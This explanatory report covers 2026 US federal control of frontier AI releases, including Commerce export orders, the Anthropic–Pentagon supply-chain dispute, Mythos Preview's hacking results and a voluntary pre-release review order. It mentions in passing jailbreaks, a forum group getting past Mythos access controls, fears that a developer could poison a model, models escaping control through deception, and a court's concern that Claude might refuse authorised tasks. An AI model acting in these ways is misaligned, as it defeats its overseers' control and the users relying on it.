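# Federal control over frontier AI releases in the United States: White House requests, Commerce Department export orders and the absence of a single framework

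## Federal bodies and their powers over an AI model

In June 2026, the United States government limited access to the newest AI models from two companies. The Commerce Department placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved customers. No statute establishes which federal body decides on the launch of an AI model, what test it applies, or where a company can appeal. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, by Gold at CNN, reported that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

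Federal control over frontier AI releases depends on powers that Congress created for other purposes (regulating sales of sensitive technology abroad, computer crime, consumer protection and government purchasing) and on companies' willingness to cooperate.

### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but the term has no single legal meaning. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. A model could lead the field in biology or mathematics and still fall outside that definition.

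Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are used to calculate the model's responses to users' text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. Customers send text through an app or their own software, the model runs in a data centre, and only the answer is sent back. The developer can therefore cut off one customer, one country or everyone, so a government order to withdraw a model can be effective. Foreign customers never receive the weights, and lawyers disagree about whether export law covers this kind of service.

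Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a computer network, and often add filters. A jailbreak gets a model to do what those safeguards should block, sometimes with only a carefully worded prompt. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and others can use it until the developer finds a fix. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), an analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security, reports that, by Anthropic's account, the government issued the June order because of reported jailbreaks.

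### Orders, executive orders and requests

Federal officials who want a company to hold back a model can issue an order under a statute, rely on the President to direct agencies through an executive order, or ask the company to do so voluntarily.

An order under a statute binds the company that receives it if the statute gives the agency the power it claims. Commerce's export powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which makes a wilful violation a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose civil fines and take away a company's export privileges. A company can contest an order it thinks is unlawful, but it risks these penalties if it ignores the order in the meantime.

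An executive order is an instruction from the President that binds the agencies of the executive branch. It applies to a private company only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the President or an agency power over that company. The 2 June order told several departments to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, and section 5 creates no right enforceable in court. A developer that stays out breaks no law, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client memorandum from the law firm Skadden, warn that it could find it harder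 to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner itself.

The disclaimer in section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority a statute already gives an agency. Commerce's power to require export licences comes from ECRA, so the order did not change it. Commerce acted against Anthropic ten days after the President signed the order.

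An informal request invokes no statute and carries no stated penalty, so it is not legally binding. But the officials who make it belong to the same government that buys models, awards contracts and issues export orders, and a company will have that in mind when it answers. OpenAI received its request after Commerce had acted against Anthropic. A source told Gold that OpenAI agreed to the request as a path towards a public launch. Courts also have little to review, since a request may have no legal finding or formal document behind it.

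### Who can do what

No agency in the table below has general power to approve or forbid a model's launch. The roles of the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and most of Treasury's, come from the White House order of 2 June. The order does not mention the Bureau of Industry and Security or the Federal Trade Commission.

| Body | Power over a model | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
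| White House offices, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy | Direct agencies; advise on which models count as covered frontier models; ask companies to limit or delay a launch | Penalise a company for refusing, unless a statute supplies the penalty |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in Commerce | Require a licence for exports and for disclosure of controlled technology to foreign persons, by public rule or private letter | Treat a transfer between Americans inside the country as an export; control software that is already public, with narrow exceptions |
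| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in Commerce | Test models before launch by agreement with their developers; help industry write voluntary standards | Demand access to a model; delay or forbid a launch |
| National Security Agency (NSA), in the Department of War | Decide, after consulting other bodies, whether a model is a covered frontier model | Attach a duty to that label under the 2 June order |
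| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies; help hospitals, banks and local authorities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models | Use those directives to command a private developer |
| Treasury | Lead a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws; help design the voluntary framework; enforce sanctions on foreign countries and persons | Approve or reject a launch |
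| Department of War | Set the terms on which it buys models; label a supplier a supply chain risk | Use that label to stop sales to the general public |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigate companies and act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as false claims about a product's safety | Make a launch wait for its approval |
| Justice Department | Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, and companies that wilfully violate export law | License models or set conditions for a launch |
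| Congress | Pass a statute that names a deciding body, a test and an appeal; question agencies and demand documents | Administer that statute or decide individual cases |

BIS and CAISI both answer to the Secretary of Commerce, so a headline about "Commerce" and AI may concern either. BIS is a regulator that writes rules with the force of law, grants and refuses licences, and punishes violations. CAISI is a testing centre with no rule-making power, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in June 2025 by reconstituting the AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

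CAISI can test models because developers give it access voluntarily. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms. By then the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers also hand over versions with weaker safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do without jailbreaking it first. If a test turns up something alarming, CAISI can only tell the developer and the rest of the government.

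The 2 June order assigns the decision on covered frontier models to the director of the NSA, so it does not make CAISI the government's main examiner. In that part of the order, Commerce is only to be consulted, through the head of NIST. CAISI has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the same kind of work under the new name, with voluntary agreements and "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks.

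The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, though Congress had not acted on the change when Levi and colleagues wrote. The department's leverage over AI companies comes mostly from being a large customer. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Just Security, this led some observers to suspect that the June order singled the company out. The suspicion was hard to test because neither the order nor its reasons were public.

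Congress could settle the matter by statute. Otherwise it has oversight, which has often been slow in export control. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023) lists the committee's past requests to the bureau, including one for monthly data on licences to sell to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Nearly nine months later, BIS sent a two-page letter without the data. It had not answered written questions from a July 2022 hearing. The committee had also requested documents including "is informed" letters, the instrument Commerce would later use on Anthropic.

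### How export control works

Several US agencies restrict exports of sensitive goods and knowledge. The State Department handles weapons, Treasury handles embargoes, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle nuclear items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles most of the rest, above all "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the President authority over dual-use exports. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS administers the controls and chairs a process in which the Defense Department and other agencies take part.

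BIS makes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under ECRA. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to nearly every item in the United States and every item of American origin wherever it is, and "item" includes software and technical know-how as well as physical goods. Published information and most published software are not covered. An exporter of an item subject to the EAR needs a licence, which is an authorisation from BIS for a particular export or other regulated activity, only where a further rule requires one. Most ordinary products can go to most countries without a licence.

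One such rule is the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items in technical detail and gives each entry a code. The code and the destination together determine whether an exporter needs a licence. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99. The text of the regulations contains an entry for model weights, 4E091, which was added by the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that the government has scrapped that rule's worldwide licence requirements, even though they still appear in the text.

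An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item, so it can apply even to an ordinary office computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* forbids anyone to send any item subject to the EAR to the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries without a licence, if the exporter knows where the item is going. "Knows" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by ignoring warning signs. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, which makes the requirement close to a ban.

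An export can also occur without anything crossing a border. If a company lets a foreign person in the United States see controlled technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program), this counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas reads controlled chip designs on a colleague's screen, the designs count as exported to India. Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, apart from certain protected individuals such as refugees. The term also covers foreign governments and entities not organised in the United States. The EAR call such a disclosure a "release", which has a narrower meaning than a product launch. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled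 form of a program that a computer runs.

A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, which circulates the application to other agencies. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS did not give those agencies ready access to all the relevant information and sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. If BIS intends to deny a licence, it sends the applicant a letter explaining why, and the applicant then has 45 days to persuade BIS otherwise.

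### "Is informed" letters

Amending the control list takes time, and an end-use control depends on what the exporter knows. BIS can avoid both problems by sending an "is informed" letter. Under the military-intelligence rule, for instance, it can notify a company individually that specific exports now need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the items will reach a forbidden end use. The government's finding replaces the exporter's knowledge. Other end-use controls, including those on weapons of mass destruction and ordinary military use, have similar clauses. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the letters are private and come from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or a designee.

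In a typical case in April 2026, Commerce wrote to at least a few American suppliers of chip-making equipment about Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, according to two people who spoke to Karen Freifeld of Reuters. The sources believed Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients. The letters concerned tools and materials for two named plants that US officials thought might make China's most advanced chips.

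Before the letter, a supplier with a machine on order for one of those plants could ship it unless some other rule prevented it. After the letter, the supplier needs a licence. It can still sell the same machine to a factory in Arizona, and the letter puts no new limit on sales to South Korea. A competitor that has received no letter has no new duty. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained of such gaps, telling Reuters that to have any effect, the measure had to cover every shipment by US toolmakers, including their overseas subsidiaries.

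Earlier letters followed a similar pattern. In 2022 BIS used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, citing the risk of military use. Nvidia told investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022). In 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The public learned of both restrictions from Nvidia's stock-market filings.

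The government now uses these letters more often. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) wrote at the time of the first Nvidia letter that BIS rarely used them. By April 2026, Freifeld described their use under the Trump administration as fairly frequent. She also noted that the restrictions in the 2022 letters later became published rules that applied to more companies, while those in the newer letters have not always done so. A restriction that never becomes a rule stays between BIS and the companies that received the letter. The chip letters concerned particular goods and destinations, but the June order covered every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States. Just Security called that breadth unprecedented.

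## 2023 to March 2026: federal rules on AI models are made and withdrawn

When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, no published federal rule set conditions for launching a frontier model. The Biden administration had required developers to report on their largest models and had placed export controls on some model weights. The Trump administration withdrew both measures within four months of taking office. In early 2026 it had its first major clash with an American AI developer, over a military contract, and used procurement law against the company.

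### Voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models for security risks before launch, involve outside experts in the testing and protect unreleased weights from theft. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments cited no statute and set no penalty for breaking them.

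*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, added a legal duty by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

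A test based only on capability is hard to apply before training, because developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the order based the reporting duty on the amount of calculation used in training. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The smallest cluster covered could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed.

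Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not let Commerce approve, delay or forbid a launch, so a company that had filed its reports could release its model regardless of what they contained.

The order based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the President powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information. For foreign users it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also underlies many sanctions. Commerce was to use that act to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. In September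 2024 BIS proposed a regulation requiring regular reports from developers, but it had not finalised it when Biden left office.

Commerce also set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after launch. These agreements let government staff test the models themselves, whereas under the executive order the companies reported their own test results.

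### Which weights the AI Diffusion Rule covered

On 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips, but it also added what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" to the control list. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its weights private. The new entry, 4E091, applied to the weights of closed models trained with about 10^26 operations or more, the same scale as in the 2023 order.

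The entry left out three groups of weights:

- weights that a developer had published, however powerful the model;
- weights of closed models below the training threshold;
- weights of closed models above the threshold that were less capable than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could already download something better.

The rule required a licence to export the weights it covered to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States or a group of close allies. It protected against foreign acquisition of the weights but did not require the government to review a model's launch. A developer that kept its weights in American data centres and sold the model's answers over the internet could launch without a licence under 4E091.

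The rule took effect immediately, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule.

### The Trump administration withdraws the rules

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instruction to collect reports from developers, and BIS took no further action on its proposed reporting regulation.

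According to Just Security, when Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. It also argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and that BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. Entry 4E091 still appears in the regulations because the instruction not to enforce the rule did not delete it.

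In June 2025 Lutnick converted the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He said that national security had for too long served as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre was to be industry's main government contact for testing, concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. Testing of frontier models remained voluntary.

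The administration then turned to state laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order argued that different rules in different states made compliance harder for AI companies, that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results, and that some states were regulating conduct beyond their borders.

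Two sections of the order could have led to federal standards. Section 6 told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt (displace) conflicting state laws. Section 7 told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI. The order itself created no reporting duty, and an executive order cannot displace a state law unless a statute or a valid federal regulation supports it.

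In the December order, the President also asked his advisers for a legislative proposal, and the White House published its framework on 20 March 2026. It recommended that Congress preempt state laws on AI development and rely on existing agencies rather than create a new AI regulator. The recommendations imposed no duty on developers and left state laws in place. A developer could still launch a frontier model without notifying any federal agency. The executive order of 2 June later offered voluntary review.

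### The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The military had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The following account of the dispute comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

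In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in domestic surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

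The department objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations its product could support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power" over operational decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, later said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the government acted, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

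Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new clause. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Lin later counted it against the government that these threats were inconsistent, since they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

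### When the designation took place

Sources date the designation to either February or March because the government announced it before completing the legal steps.

- **26 February:** Amodei publicly rejected the department's terms.
- **27 February:** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post on his social media platform. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, effective immediately.
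- **2 March:** Michael signed the four-page memorandum that set out the department's reasons.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally made the designation.
- **4 March:** Anthropic received two letters dated the day before, each invoking a different statute.

The formal designation therefore dates from 3 March, although the campaign against Anthropic began on 27 February. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) pointed out at the time that neither February post cited any legal authority. Agencies still began removing Claude the same day, and Lin later treated Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors as a final agency action that a court could review.

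Negotiations had not ended either. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

### Two statutes and two courts

Both statutes named in the letters allow the government to exclude a risky supplier from certain purchases. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the Defense Department's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers a wider set of government technology purchases. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under section 4713 (A&O Shearman, *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues*, 2026). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in California.

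| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious functions or other manipulation of a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

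In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The statute allows exclusion only where no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the department had not explained which such measures it had considered.

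Much of the case concerned what Anthropic could do to Claude after delivery. Michael had warned in his memorandum that the company could disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a model running on the department's systems, and the government did not rebut it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivery. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and that the government had not explained in the record why those tests would miss such tampering.

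Lin did not require the military to buy Claude and said the department could choose another supplier by lawful means, but she objected to the wider punishment of Anthropic. She rejected the company's separate claim that Trump's directive exceeded the President's powers. Anthropic had estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures returned.

In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict. In September the majority upheld the designation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department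 "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. On this reading, a supplier can be designated without a hostile motive, because the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). She and the majority disagreed over the word "manipulate". The majority took it to include arranging, operating or controlling a product, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That definition would cover many ordinary choices by a software supplier. Henderson's narrower reading fits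 better with the neighbouring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", but gives the government less protection against a supplier whose openly stated limits could still disrupt an operation.

The difference in wording explains part of the split between the courts. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute, but it rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Lin had ruled the other way on those claims, using much of the same history. The section 4713 restrictions still apply to contractors, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises them to keep treating the designation as an active compliance requirement. It adds that the ruling could put other American suppliers at risk if their terms of use conflict with the government's plans. The designation does not affect public launches, but under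 the ruling a developer's safety restrictions can become grounds for excluding it from government work.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before all its active judges if necessary. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

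## April to 2 June 2026: Mythos Preview and the order on voluntary review

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, while it was still fighting its supply chain designation in two courts. It gave the model only to selected organisations because it considered the model too good at breaking into computer systems to release publicly. The administration had spent its first year withdrawing AI rules, but within weeks of the announcement it was drafting an executive order on government access to such models.

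### What Mythos Preview could do

Most large programs contain errors, and some are vulnerabilities, which let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. A vulnerability that the program's makers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, and it has no fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the limited-access programme, reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

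An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), compared the model with the company's earlier Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. A thousand runs against OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

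Outsiders could not check most of this because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. Contractors paid by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute set puzzles in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, and no model had solved any at that level before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared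 with 16 for Opus 4.6.

No defenders watched the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers gave it access to the network at the start. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but the institute could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk.

A month later, the gap between Anthropic and its rivals looked small. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. Anthropic's decision to hold back one model could therefore give defenders only limited extra time.

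### Who got the model, and who tried to decide

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to buy time. Carlini and colleagues expected tools like it to favour defenders eventually, but thought attackers might have the advantage at first if developers were careless about access. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and wanted better safeguards before offering models of that strength widely. On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private online forum got past the controls and into the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

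Federal officials tried to influence who else got access. Amodei attended a White House meeting on 17 April, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) linked to the administration's own wish for wider use of the model. At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the White House was concerned about misuse and that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use, which included work at the NSA. Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web attributes the objection to the White House as a whole and identifies no office or statute behind it.

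The second reason is more a customer's complaint than a regulator's. The objection did not stop the expansion altogether. By early June, Anthropic had extended the programme to more companies and other countries, according to Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026).

Several federal agency technology chiefs wanted to use Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in their own networks. Five people described frustration with the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, to Defense One. One said the office had largely kept agencies from making their own decisions about using the model, and described a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic. Another said the office had in some cases lobbied for wider access. The office did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. All five spoke anonymously, so their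 accounts are evidence of how agencies saw the office rather than of what instructions it gave.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Cairncross was one of several officials negotiating access to the model for civilian agencies, and that the cybersecurity agency CISA did not have it. The White House budget office, which oversees how agencies buy and use technology, told Nextgov/FCW that it had no policy process under way on the matter (*OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, 2026).

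### The draft order and the cancelled signing

Officials disagreed about how far to go. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised a Politico report that described three camps. David Sacks, who had left his post as the President's AI and crypto adviser in March, opposed new controls. Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on the strongest models. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government an early look voluntarily. Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, had also suggested licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

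Bessent pushed hardest. In April he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called in bank executives to discuss what Mythos Preview could do to the financial system. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites a report that Bessent acted because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Congress had created Cairncross's office in 2021 to coordinate responses to this kind of problem.

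The draft followed the Wiles and Bessent approach. It offered a voluntary process in which developers would give the government a model up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) relays a report that companies lobbied to cut that to 14 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary vetting.

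The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Accounts conflict over who persuaded Trump not to sign. Politico credited a call from Sacks that morning. The Washington Post also reported calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and the news site Semafor named all three men. Musk said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) placed all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which does not settle whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before or after the decision. Sacks's part is the best supported. Politico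 also reported another explanation, that too few chief executives could attend.

Sacks argued that review would slow American companies and that a voluntary process could later become compulsory. He accepted that Mythos Preview was a real concern, but said on his podcast that government approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because developers were already keeping such models from the public. Anthropic had done so with Mythos Preview, but only by its own choice.

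In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) conceded that a developer that took part would launch later than one that did not, and that officials who helped to choose trusted partners could favour some companies over others. They thought the security benefit outweighed these drawbacks, and argued that without the order government access would continue through back channels, on terms set case by case. The objection to Anthropic's expansion plan three weeks earlier fits that description. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the right had asked Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

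Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, and Trump signed it on 2 June. Its section on frontier models is almost word for word the same as in the draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* had published in full. The signed order cut the 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, where the draft had listed only the head of NIST.

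### How the review works

Section 3 of the White House order makes the departments of the Treasury, War (through the NSA director) and Homeland Security (through the CISA director) jointly responsible for building the tests and designing the framework. The order gives them 60 days, until 1 August 2026, and requires them to consult the President's science adviser, Wiles (through Cairncross) and Commerce (through NIST). Under the framework, a model would pass through four steps.

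1. The government runs classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the result. Agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate".
2. The government compares the result with a threshold. A model that reaches it is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting Cairncross, the science adviser, CISA and others in the Department of War.
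3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to other trusted partners. The framework must include protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

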